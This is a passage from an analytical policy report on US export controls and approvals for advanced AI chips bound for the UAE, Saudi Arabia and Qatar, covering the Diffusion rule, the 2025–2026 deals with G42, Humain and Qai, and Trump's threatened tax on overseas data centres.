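Sam Altman courted the Emirati government in public too. In February 2024 he told a Dubai summit by video that the UAE could be the world's "regulatory sandbox" for testing AI, as Newman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*. He was also seeking the US government's support for his AI chip venture. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Seeks US Blessing to Raise Billions for AI Chips* reports that he met the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and considered it essential to work with the government on the venture's approvals, timing and structure.

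Some White House officials and leaders in Congress feared that data centres in the UAE could give China indirect access to important technology. Sihao Huang of RAND said researchers had found evidence of Emirati universities working with Chinese universities with ties to the Chinese military. OpenAI could not ignore these worries because it needed the agreement of the officials who controlled chip exports.

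By September 2024 Altman had changed strategy and was trying to win officials over by helping to build data centres in the United States first. At a White House meeting that month he presented a study proposing American sites that would each cost $100 billion, hold two million chips and use five gigawatts. G42 and its partners later planned the same capacity for the Abu Dhabi campus. Altman also warned officials that China would work with the UAE if the United States did not.

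The objections to building data centres in the Gulf did not extend to Gulf investment in American AI. OpenAI was spending about $7 billion a year and had annual sales of just over $3 billion. While it was turning to American sites, MGX was among the potential investors in its $6.5 billion funding round. Four months later MGX became a founding shareholder of the American Stargate project.

This is the clearest early case of Washington accepting Gulf money while resisting a Gulf location, though "refused" would be too strong. The New York Times described concern and political pressure but did not report that BIS had turned down an application, and OpenAI, the Commerce Department and the UAE were still in talks. Building in America first also left open the option of building in the Gulf later.

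### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft went further than OpenAI by making a deal with the Emirati company G42 and then applying for the chips. In April 2024 it announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. Under the deal, G42 was to build data centres. The two companies backed the deal with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments, and G42 reportedly removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware from its data centres, according to Lawfare.

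In mid-September, despite the assurances, Microsoft still lacked licences for some of the components it needed, according to a Financial Times article cited by Transformer. Bloomberg reported that the administration was also considering a cap on AI chip exports to the Middle East. American law requires BIS to keep most licensing information confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether the licences were delayed because officials distrusted G42, were negotiating conditions or were waiting for a general policy.

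Meanwhile, the two governments were drawing closer. President Biden met the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, at the White House that September. CSIS says the visit produced an AI cooperation agreement, but The New York Times reported at the time that the leaders had only told officials to draft a memorandum. Neither an agreement nor a memorandum would have replaced the licence requirement.

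Officials could also expect many more applications. Amazon had committed $5.3 billion to build at least three data centres in Saudi Arabia, and Google announced a partnership with the Public Investment Fund that autumn. Deciding on each shipment separately would become harder as these projects multiplied.

### Approval in advance

In October 2024 BIS opened its Validated End User programme to data centres. Exporters could send controlled chips to an approved data centre without a licence for each shipment. The programme covered every country for which the chips needed a licence, except those under an American arms embargo, so Gulf data centres could apply.

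In return, an applicant had to show that its site was secure and disclose its owners and users. BIS could also ask for inspections, regular reports and commitments from the host government. BIS later clarified that the owner of the chips should apply and that, if another company operated them, both companies needed approval. If G42 had bought chips for Microsoft to run, officials would have had to examine both.

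Three months later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the Diffusion rule, set out detailed conditions for approved companies:

| Subject | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Show that China and other embargoed states had no control or influence over it |
| Building | Have no windows in server areas, and either constant guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response |
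| Staff | Vet everyone with access, and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, armed forces or intelligence services |
| Computer security | Meet a demanding US government standard, with an outside assessor certifying compliance every year |
| Records | Report its chips to BIS twice a year, and keep records for five years |
| Use | Not support censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human-rights abuses |

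The condition on use might have been the hardest to enforce in the Gulf, because an inspector can count chips and check for windows but cannot easily tell whether a government customer is analysing traffic or tracking dissidents. According to Lawfare, the UAE has been eager to reassure Washington about China but has done little to address concerns about human rights and digital surveillance.

### What the Diffusion rule allowed the Gulf

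BIS issued the Diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. The bureau accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead. But it argued that sending advanced models, or the chips to make them, to any other country, even an ally, increased the risk of theft or diversion.

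The rule required a licence for advanced chips everywhere in the world, and then made exceptions according to where the buyer was and where it had its headquarters:

| Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Companies based there could generally import chips without a licence if they certified how they would use them |
| China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo, plus Macau | BIS would normally refuse |
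| All other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar | Companies could get chips up to certain ceilings |

BIS set the ceilings in units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed that its later rule on remote access also uses. At 15,800 units for each H100, they come to:

| Route into a Gulf country | Ceiling in units | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million for each buyer each year | 1,700 H100s |
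| Ordinary licences | 790 million for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 H100s |
| Ordinary licences, if the host government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 H100s |
| Local company with Validated End User status | 5.06 billion for each company in each country by 2027 | 320,000 H100s |

The UAE could have received more than its limit of 50,000 H100s, because chips for approved companies did not count towards the limit and several approved companies could operate in the same country. If BIS had approved G42, it might have obtained more than six times the country's ordinary allowance.

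Its allowance would have begun at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and risen every quarter until the start of 2027. BIS chose the figures to keep each company's clusters about a year behind the size it thought laboratories would need to train the most advanced models. To get this status, a local company also needed its government to have an arrangement with Washington. Either government could end the arrangement, and the company might then lose its status.

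The ceilings would have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have more than twice the H100's performance score, so 5.06 billion units would cover fewer than 160,000 of them. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* estimates that 35,000 Blackwells fill a 100-megawatt data centre. On that basis, an approved Emirati company could have filled less than half a gigawatt of data centres with its own chips by 2027.

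### A company with a million chips

American companies had a separate route. An approved American company could build in any country that was not under an arms embargo, as long as it kept:

- at least 50 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States;
- at least 75 per cent in the United States and the 18 allies together;
- no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group.

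Suppose an American cloud company owns one million identical chips, again at two kilowatts each:

| Location | Limit | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | 500,000 or more | 1 GW or more |
| All countries outside the United States and the 18 allies | At most 25% | 250,000 or fewer | 0.5 GW or less |
| The UAE | At most 7% | 70,000 or fewer | 0.14 GW or less |

A one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would hold about 500,000 of these chips, so the company could fill only 14 per cent of it. To fill the campus by itself, the company would need more than seven million chips worldwide, or about 5.7 million if each chip used slightly more power, as OpenAI's 2024 study assumed.

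The company could also put 70,000 chips each in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. That would bring its Gulf total to 210,000 chips, or 0.42 gigawatts, and leave only 40,000 chips for all the other countries outside the allied group, including Brazil and India.

A gigawatt campus would still have been possible under the rule. Eight companies of this size could have filled one together, and a local company such as G42 could have added chips under its own ceiling. But the rule would have made it difficult for one American company to concentrate that much of its computing power in the Gulf. This would also have limited the host's leverage, because a company that lost its Emirati site would have kept at least 93 per cent of its chips.

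BIS counted chips by owner, grouping each company with its parent and subsidiaries. If Oracle had owned the chips in Stargate UAE, they would have counted towards Oracle's 7 per cent, even with OpenAI using them. An AI laboratory that owned few chips could therefore have depended on the UAE for much more than 7 per cent of its computing by renting from several owners there.

The percentages also favoured the largest companies. A hyperscaler with five million chips could have placed 350,000 in the UAE, while a neocloud with 100,000 could have placed only 7,000. An American company without this status could still have applied for a licence for each shipment. The rule appears to have set no numerical limit on those licences, but BIS could have refused any of them.

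### Limits on training and model weights

The share limits would not have kept frontier training out of the Gulf. An H100 can perform about a thousand trillion operations a second at the precision laboratories commonly use for training. If the company's 70,000 chips in the UAE were H100s running at 40 per cent of that speed, they could perform 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) operations in about six weeks.

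BIS therefore added a direct ban. Without its permission, an approved company could not train a closed model (one whose developer does not publish the weights) with 10²⁶ operations or more outside the United States and the 18 allies. The company could still adapt an existing model in the Gulf if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used in the original training, and it could run finished models there for customers.

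The same threshold determined when exporters needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad. BIS reasoned that a single theft could spread a model permanently, because thieves can copy weights with ordinary computers. It would normally have refused to let a Gulf company hold the weights, but an American company could have kept them at a Gulf site it owned or operated, if the site met the security conditions. OpenAI could therefore have run its best model in Abu Dhabi for Emirati customers, but it would have had to train that model elsewhere.

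The rule exempted models with published weights, since anyone could already download them. It also exempted closed models that had less training than would be needed to match the best published model, so the controls would have applied to fewer models as published ones improved.

The number of operations is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. BIS called it a "reasonable proxy" for ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It also noted that better algorithms had let developers of closed models get more ability from the same computing power. A very capable model that was trained efficiently could therefore have fallen below the threshold, and neither the training ban nor the licence requirement for weights would have applied to it.

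### Objections and rescission

The rule put many friendly countries in the same group as the Gulf states. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of close allies, so Polish and Portuguese buyers, who had not needed licences before, would have faced the same ceilings as Saudi ones. This was harder to justify than the limits on the Gulf, for which BIS had already required licences in 2023.

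Transformer warned in late 2024 that export bans could push Gulf governments towards China and slow American AI. That worry applies less to the Diffusion rule, which would have let far more chips into the Gulf than China could have supplied. But the rule's ceilings were low for a country that wanted a five-gigawatt campus, and BIS had not said what would happen to them after 2027.

Companies objected to the paperwork and to the government deciding where they could build. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected only about 800 additional filings, but an American cloud company would have had to track its computing power in every country and give 60 days' notice before moving chips between some of them. The public record of the rule lists 67 comments (BIS, 2025).

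On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the AI diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Just Security notes that the announcement came just before President Trump's visit to the Gulf, where he announced the first of the agreements that replaced the rule.

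The decision freed Polish buyers from a new licence requirement but left in force the one that BIS had imposed on the Gulf in 2023. Gulf governments no longer faced the ceilings or the ban on frontier training, though they still needed Washington's permission for each large delivery of chips.

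## What has Washington allowed since May 2025, and on what conditions?

Since May 2025 the US government has agreed to let hundreds of thousands of advanced chips go to the Gulf, most of them for data centres that American companies will run. The buyers have accepted security conditions, though few of the details are public. The UAE has also promised to support American data centres as large as its own. Construction in the UAE is far behind what Washington has allowed. At the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, engineers were only starting to test the first 200 megawatts in December 2026.

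### The UAE framework

President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after the Trump administration announced the end of the Diffusion rule. Their governments signed an AI agreement the same day. The U.S. Department of Commerce said G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Only American hyperscalers and "approved cloud service providers" would have access to the computing power, and the two governments would cooperate on checking customers' identities.

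The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) sets out what the UAE promised in return. The UAE would bring its national-security regulations closer to American ones and protect American technology from diversion. It would also make a matching investment, meaning that it would "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE.

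The fact sheet gives no number of chips, and the figures come from people who described a draft to reporters. Freifeld reported in the Reuters article *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that, under the draft, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest. Freifeld's sources expected that the terms might change, and one of them described growing opposition inside the government, so SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* overstated the draft when it called this a "guaranteed import quota".

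Critics worried most about G42's share. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that this share could give the company as much computing power as 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, around four times what the Diffusion rule would have allowed. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever separate completely from China. John Moolenaar, the top Republican on the House committee on China, wanted "verifiable guardrails" before any agreement. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that China was catching up quickly and that the country with the fastest-growing network of partners would win.

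The Commerce Department presented the campus mainly as a place for inference. Nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, so American companies could serve them from there with little delay. But the administration had just dropped the Diffusion rule's ban on training frontier models in the Gulf, and the White House fact sheet mentions no new limit on training. Hawkins and colleagues also found it unclear whether Chinese companies could train models on the chips remotely. BIS did not settle that question until its rule of November 2026.

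The Emirati ambassador in Washington gave a target of 200 megawatts in 2026 for Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

### The first licences

The framework did not remove the 2023 licence requirement, so BIS still had to approve the shipments. Later in 2025, BIS issued licences for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. TechInformed, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reported that the UAE had first committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States. BIS therefore seems to have waited for that commitment before issuing the licences.

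In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each company could buy a different number of another model, as long as the total computing power stayed within the limit. American companies were to get most of the chips in the draft UAE quota, but these approvals were entirely for companies backed by Gulf states.

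G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not describe. The people who spoke to Hawkins for *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* would not describe them either. The Diffusion rule's requirements for approved data centres were public, and included server rooms without windows and a yearly review by an outside assessor. G42 and Humain may face equally strict conditions, but outsiders can't check.

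The Saudi deals had begun in May 2025, when President Trump visited Riyadh and announced Saudi commitments that included large orders with the American chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Nvidia was to send Humain 18,000 GB300 chips first. By November the two governments had an AI partnership agreement, which the Commerce Department cited when it approved the sale to Humain.

On the day of the approval, Humain announced plans to buy 600,000 chips from Nvidia, according to Business Recorder. The 35,000 it was allowed to import was less than 6 per cent of that. Humain and xAI also plan to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. The department's statement mentions no Saudi promise to match such data centres with others in the United States.

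G42 has volunteered one safeguard that is at least partly public. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot system called the Common Operating Picture, which is meant to show American officials in real time how G42 is using its American chips. The system keeps a cryptographic record of every job and every "token", a small piece of text that a language model processes. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised the idea and stressed that it was voluntary.

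Such a system could help expose hidden rental, but it depends on G42 knowing who its customers are. If a shell company passed G42's identity checks, the system would record its work as that of an approved customer. The embassy, which is promoting the partnership, gives no results from the pilot.

### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS largely stopped reviewing individual chip shipments to the most important buyers in the UAE and started approving the buyers themselves. It moved the country into a group of close partners called A:5, whose members don't normally need licences for advanced chips. For the UAE, however, BIS kept the licence requirement and exempted three sets of buyers, which the Federal Register lists:

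- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, namely Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI;
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42.

The rule, which American exporters must follow, sets no limit on how many chips these buyers may import. Eight months earlier, G42 had permission for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. It can now order as many chips as Nvidia will sell it, although the May 2025 framework may still contain a quota.

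Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense Department, which normally helps review export licences. Some of the department's officials had doubted G42. BIS expected the changes to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year, and $950 in paperwork, but a single licence can cover tens of thousands of chips.

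The American companies got better terms than G42. They can also import other controlled equipment for their data centres, such as thermal cameras for security, and their exemption has no end date. G42 and Core42 have an exemption only for chips, servers and related items, and it expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. (Some law firms give the date as 10 April, exactly nine months after the rule took effect, but the rule itself has 6 April, which is 270 days after.)

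The rule doesn't define what it means for the two companies to "become U.S. companies" by then, so the condition could be easy or very hard to meet. If registration is enough, G42 could set up a new parent company in Delaware without changing who owns or runs it. According to Freifeld, G42's shareholders include Mubadala, the Emirati ruling family and the American investment firm Silver Lake, and Sheikh Tahnoon is its chairman. If BIS insists on American control, Abu Dhabi would have to give up power over its most important technology company. It might prefer to let the exemption lapse and go back to asking for licences, especially if G42 has imported plenty of chips by then, since the rule doesn't require G42 to return them.

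### Nationality and location

Between November 2023 and July 2026, an exporter needed a licence to send an H100 chip to Abu Dhabi, whether the buyer was Microsoft or G42. Whether an exporter needs a licence now depends on which companies receive and use the chip.

Suppose G42 has built a hall at Stargate UAE with room for 10,000 chips. If Oracle receives the chips and runs them for OpenAI, the exporter doesn't need a licence, because both companies are on the list. If SoftBank receives and runs them in the same hall, with the same guards, power supply and local police, the exporter does need one. SoftBank is a partner in the project but is not on the list, and neither are Nvidia, Cisco or Anthropic.

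The exemption depends mainly on who operates and uses a data centre, not on who finances it or owns the building. A fund such as MGX could apparently finance Oracle's chips without being on the list, as long as Oracle received them and only approved companies used them. Anthropic could probably also rent computing time from Amazon in Abu Dhabi, since BIS has traditionally not treated such rentals as exports.

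Oracle would still need a licence to put the same 10,000 chips in Riyadh or Doha, although it would have a good chance of getting one.

Washington has practical reasons to rely on a company's nationality. An American company has most of its staff, property and customers in the United States, so prosecutors and regulators can punish it for letting chips or models reach China. Such a company also has its own reasons to guard its models from a host government. Officials have much less power over a company whose owners and managers live in Abu Dhabi, which may be why they want G42 to become American.

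But the July rule has no equivalent of the Diffusion rule's 7 per cent limit, so an American cloud company on the list could legally place all its chips in the UAE. Having an American company run a data centre makes secret diversion less likely, but it doesn't stop the host country from cutting off the electricity, and it didn't protect Amazon's data centres from Iranian drones in March 2026.

### MGX and the Trump family's stablecoin

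In one sentence of the July rule, BIS says it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE. MGX is not exempt from licensing, but it can expect approval. BIS explained why it was treating the UAE better, but not why it singled out MGX.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected on the day BIS announced the rule. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using USD1, a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to President Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.

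USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to always be worth one dollar. The issuer typically takes a dollar for each token, puts the money into safe assets such as government debt, and keeps the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. World Liberty could therefore profit from MGX's decision to pay in USD1, even though MGX was investing in Binance.

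Warren also objected to a second transaction. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty, and that Trump had made $263 million in connection with the deal. The Wall Street Journal had reported the purchase in January 2026. She wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify to Congress about the rule and its security risks. In a later letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, she cited a Politico report that government staff had warned of major security risks and that the White House had gone ahead anyway.

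The administration gives strategic reasons for the chip exemptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help in the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. It also presents the exemptions as a way of carrying out the May 2025 framework.

The rest of the rule partly supports this account. It removed restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes and made it easier for the Emirati armed forces to get military equipment, and neither change seems likely to help MGX. The administration has also approved chips for Saudi Arabia and Qatar, so it was probably willing to supply the UAE regardless of any payment.

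None of this explains the sentence about MGX. The president's family had a financial interest in a company that benefited from MGX's money, and his administration then promised MGX favourable treatment. That is a serious conflict of interest even if no official acted on it. The transactions and their timing do not prove that the payments influenced the rule. The staff warnings that Politico described, and any record of who added the sentence and why, would be better evidence.

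### Qatar's 300,000 chips

The most recent agreement came on 23 November 2026, three days after President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qai and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate. Qai could get a third of the chips, compared with the fifth reserved for G42 in the draft UAE quota.

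The department said the security conditions cover physical access, remote access and customer checks, but gave no details. BIS is to monitor compliance continuously. The department has only agreed to "authorize" the exports, so exporters still need licences, and BIS can hold up a delivery if Qai or an American operator breaks the conditions. BIS gave up that power over G42 in July, at least until April 2027.

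The announcement refers to the economic partnership of May 2025 and the value of the chip sales, but contains no promise that Qatar will match its data centres with American ones. The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) reports that the two countries also signed a memorandum on critical minerals.

The Commerce Department values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars", which looks high for the chips alone. Business Recorder put 35,000 Blackwells, the generation that includes the GB300, at about $1 billion in 2025, or roughly $29,000 each. At that price, 300,000 would cost less than $9 billion. Even a $20 billion total would require a price of about $67,000 per chip. The department may have included servers and networking equipment, or it may expect Qatar to buy newer and more expensive chips by 2028.

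### How much of this is running?

A limit on the number of chips is easier to judge when converted to electricity. Just Security estimates that 100 megawatts can power 35,000 Blackwells, or about 2.9 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, Qatar's 300,000 chips would need nearly 0.9 gigawatts if they were all Blackwells, rather than the 0.6 gigawatts implied by the two kilowatts per chip used in earlier examples.

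| | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Draft UAE quota, each year | 500,000 | 1.4 GW |
| G42's part of that quota, each year | 100,000 | 0.3 GW |
| G42's approval of November 2025 | 35,000 | 0.1 GW |
| Humain's approval of November 2025 | 35,000 | 0.1 GW |
| Humain's planned purchases | 600,000 | 1.7 GW |
| Qatar's limit through 2028 | 300,000 | 0.9 GW |
| American-operated part of Qatar's limit | 200,000 | 0.6 GW |
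| First two buildings at the Abu Dhabi campus | About 70,000 | 0.2 GW |

The draft quota would let the UAE import 1.5 million chips over three years. They would need about 4.3 gigawatts of power, enough to fill most of the original campus by the end of 2027. If the quota lasted until 2030, the UAE could import three million chips, which would need about 8.6 gigawatts.

These conversions will become less accurate because newer chips tend to draw more power and do more work. Unlike the Diffusion rule's ceilings, the draft UAE quota and the Qatari limit count chips rather than performance, so the same allowance will provide more computing power with each new generation. The UAE draft left the definition of an advanced chip to a later working group.

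The UAE has finished far less data-centre capacity than the chips allowed under the draft quota would fill. Besides the first 200 megawatts at the campus, Khazna was about to hand over a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, another of the seven emirates, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). The two sites could hold about 105,000 Blackwell chips. The draft quota would have let the UAE import a million chips by the end of 2026, although some of those would have gone to other data centres.

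Stargate UAE could still meet its first target, but only just. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* reported that the first phase was expected to be operating before the end of the year. The UAE Embassy gives a larger figure, 500 megawatts, for 2026, which fits neither the ambassador's original target nor the buildings Khazna has finished. The embassy also reports that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, but doesn't say how many.

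The remaining 4.8 gigawatts are much less certain. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new design with several smaller sites, or how it would affect the cost and schedule (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Electricity is another constraint, because at full capacity the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

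Export policy is probably not limiting the Abu Dhabi campus for now. The UAE needs finished buildings, power and protection from attack before it can use anything like 500,000 chips a year. Humain's November approval, by contrast, covers only enough chips to fill a fifth of the 500-megawatt data centre it plans with xAI. Humain would need further approvals to fill the rest, unless xAI obtained its own licences.

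### Has the UAE matched its data centres?

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the UAE "reaffirmed" in July 2026 that it would make matching investments. It is impossible to tell whether the UAE is keeping this promise, because neither government appears to have published a total or a list of the investments that count, and because officials and reporters have described the promise in different ways.

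The UAE can meet the White House's version of the condition by investing in, building or financing data centres, which are compared by size and power. The stricter draft that Freifeld described would have required G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE. The first licences were tied to a "reciprocal investment amount", which suggests a comparison in dollars.

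Even the White House's version leaves a lot of room. Aligned, for example, has about 6.4 gigawatts running or planned, some of it outside the United States. Suppose that MGX owns a fifth of the company, which is only a guess, and that a gigawatt of American capacity costs $50 billion with its chips:

| What counts as a match | Most that Aligned could contribute | Enough for the first 0.2 GW in Abu Dhabi? | Enough for all 5 GW? |
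|---|---|---|---|
| All the American capacity of any company in which the UAE invests | Up to 6.4 GW | Yes | Perhaps |
| Only the UAE's share of that capacity | Up to 1.3 GW | Yes | No |
| Only new capacity that Emirati money pays for | 0.1 GW | No | No |

The last row assumes that MGX provided all of the $5 billion that the buyers committed to construction, so the true figure is probably lower. MGX's reported $7 billion for the American Stargate project would add about 140 megawatts. Together, the two investments could add slightly more capacity than the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi. But MGX joined Stargate four months before the framework, and it is unclear whether investments made before it count.

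The strictest measure best fits the purpose of the promise, because new construction would keep American capacity growing in step with the campus, while buying shares in existing data centres adds no computing power by itself. Building the full five gigawatts would cost the UAE about $250 billion if Emirati investors paid for everything.

The total of Emirati investment in America can't replace such an account. In the July rule, BIS valued the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, but the White House had put it at $35 billion in 2023. Foreign direct investment normally means a lasting stake in a business, and it can't plausibly have grown almost thirtyfold in three years. BIS may have included other shares and bonds, or money that the UAE had promised but not yet invested.

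Just Security concluded in August 2026 that it was unclear what the United States had received for relaxing its controls on the UAE. The new rule also makes it harder to insist on matching investment. While G42 needed licences, BIS could hold back the next shipment until the money arrived. Since July, BIS has been able to apply that pressure only by threatening to remove G42 from the approved list, which would cause a much more public dispute. BIS could ask for an account of what the UAE has built in America before it decides whether to extend G42's exemption in April 2027.

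## Is Washington turning back towards keeping compute at home?

President Trump says he wants American companies to build their data centres in the United States, but as of early December 2026 he does not appear to have changed any rule to require it. His administration is still approving chips for the Gulf. The chip bills that Congress has debated most are mainly about China and would do little to limit what American companies build in Abu Dhabi or Doha.

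### The threat of 20 November

Trump made his threat at a White House news conference, just after a summit in China with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he said. He then partly took it back, saying "If they do that, they can," but promised to put "a tremendous tax on them". According to Mollman, Trump called this a breaking story he hadn't yet told his own staff.

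News outlets disagreed about what Trump meant. Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, reported that Trump was looking to ban American companies from building AI data centres abroad. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) described a tax rather than a complete ban, which fits his words better. But Trump also said his administration would not allow a planned data centre in Finland.

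Trump did not name the company behind the Finnish plan. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* that Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion in four Finnish sites. Finland was one of the 18 close allies for which the Diffusion rule would have required little paperwork from American companies. If Trump was serious about the Finnish example, his threat is tougher on data centres in close allies than the rule his administration dropped for being too restrictive.

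Trump's main argument was that China "will take all of them" if data centres go abroad. *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026) links this to reports that Chinese companies train their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. BIS had addressed that problem a few days earlier with its rule on remote access, and at least two chipmakers reportedly suspended some shipments in response. Taxing Google's data centres in Finland would do little more to keep Chinese companies from training models abroad.

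Trump also wants the investment. He said that if companies wouldn't build in Texas or California, they would go to West Virginia.

It is unclear which data centres he would tax. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta already run many abroad, and Amazon plans to invest €18 billion in Germany next year. Deutscher notes that many cloud data centres hold AI chips alongside ordinary servers, and that some are older than today's language models.

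The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the news conference, but none of its releases that day set out a policy. No executive order, draft bill or fuller explanation appears to have followed by early December.

### How does the threat fit with the Qatar deal?

Three days later the Commerce Department agreed to let Qatar receive up to 300,000 advanced chips. The two positions are compatible if Trump wants to tax American companies that build abroad but is happy to let American chipmakers sell there. The tax would then not apply to the 100,000 chips for Qai, a Qatari company, but it could apply to the other 200,000, which are for American companies' data centres in Qatar.

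That would be an odd way to keep computing power at home. It would discourage Microsoft, but not Qai, from building in Doha, even though Washington has more control over Microsoft.

A simpler explanation is that nobody had coordinated the tax and the agreement. Trump said his officials didn't know about the tax, and they must have been negotiating an agreement of that size for some time. He may also have wanted to reassure American voters after the midterm elections, in which data centres were a contentious issue, or to pressure companies that were choosing between sites.

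The Qatar agreement is a better guide to current policy because it commits a department to specific numbers and dates. Companies have also kept announcing projects. On 30 November, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, Morningstar reported.

### Could the president impose such a tax?

Only Congress can create a new federal tax, as Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, notes. Trump did not say whether he would ask it to, or which existing power he might use instead. He has several, but each would do something different from what he described:

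| Route | Does it need Congress? | What it could do to an American data centre in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| New tax on companies that build abroad | Yes | Tax the building, the chips or the profits |
| National-security tariff (Section 232) | No | Raise the price of its chips, but only if they pass through the United States |
| Tariff or fee over unfair trade (Section 301) | No | Charge for services sold from the host country, if officials find that its government acted unfairly |
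| Export licensing | No | Refuse the chips or attach conditions |
| Emergency powers | No | Restrict the company's foreign investments, but not impose a tariff |

An American tariff on imported chips doesn't normally affect those that go straight from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi, but it would make American data centres more expensive. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that extending chip and server tariffs to data centres would cost the United States about $180 billion a year, almost a quarter of what the hyperscalers expect to spend this year. CCIA represents technology companies that would pay much of the bill, so it has a reason to choose high estimates, but it is right that the cost would fall on the United States. The president could try to get round this by exempting only companies that build at home.

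He could also require Gulf-bound chips to pass through the United States. The administration did this for some sales to China in January 2026. Those chips must enter the United States for testing first, and the importer pays a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive. A similar rule for the Gulf would work like a tax on building there. Companies would probably challenge it in court, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

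Emergency powers are less useful than they once seemed. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the main emergency-powers law does not let the president impose tariffs. He might still use the law to restrict investment abroad, but he would have to declare an emergency over data centres in places like Finland, soon after his officials agreed to let chips go to Qatar.

Export licensing is his strongest legal authority. BIS can immediately refuse to license chip exports to Saudi Arabia or Qatar, and it could restore the licence requirement for American companies in the UAE by changing its July rule. But it can't charge a fee for a licence, so he could use licensing to stop projects but not to tax them.

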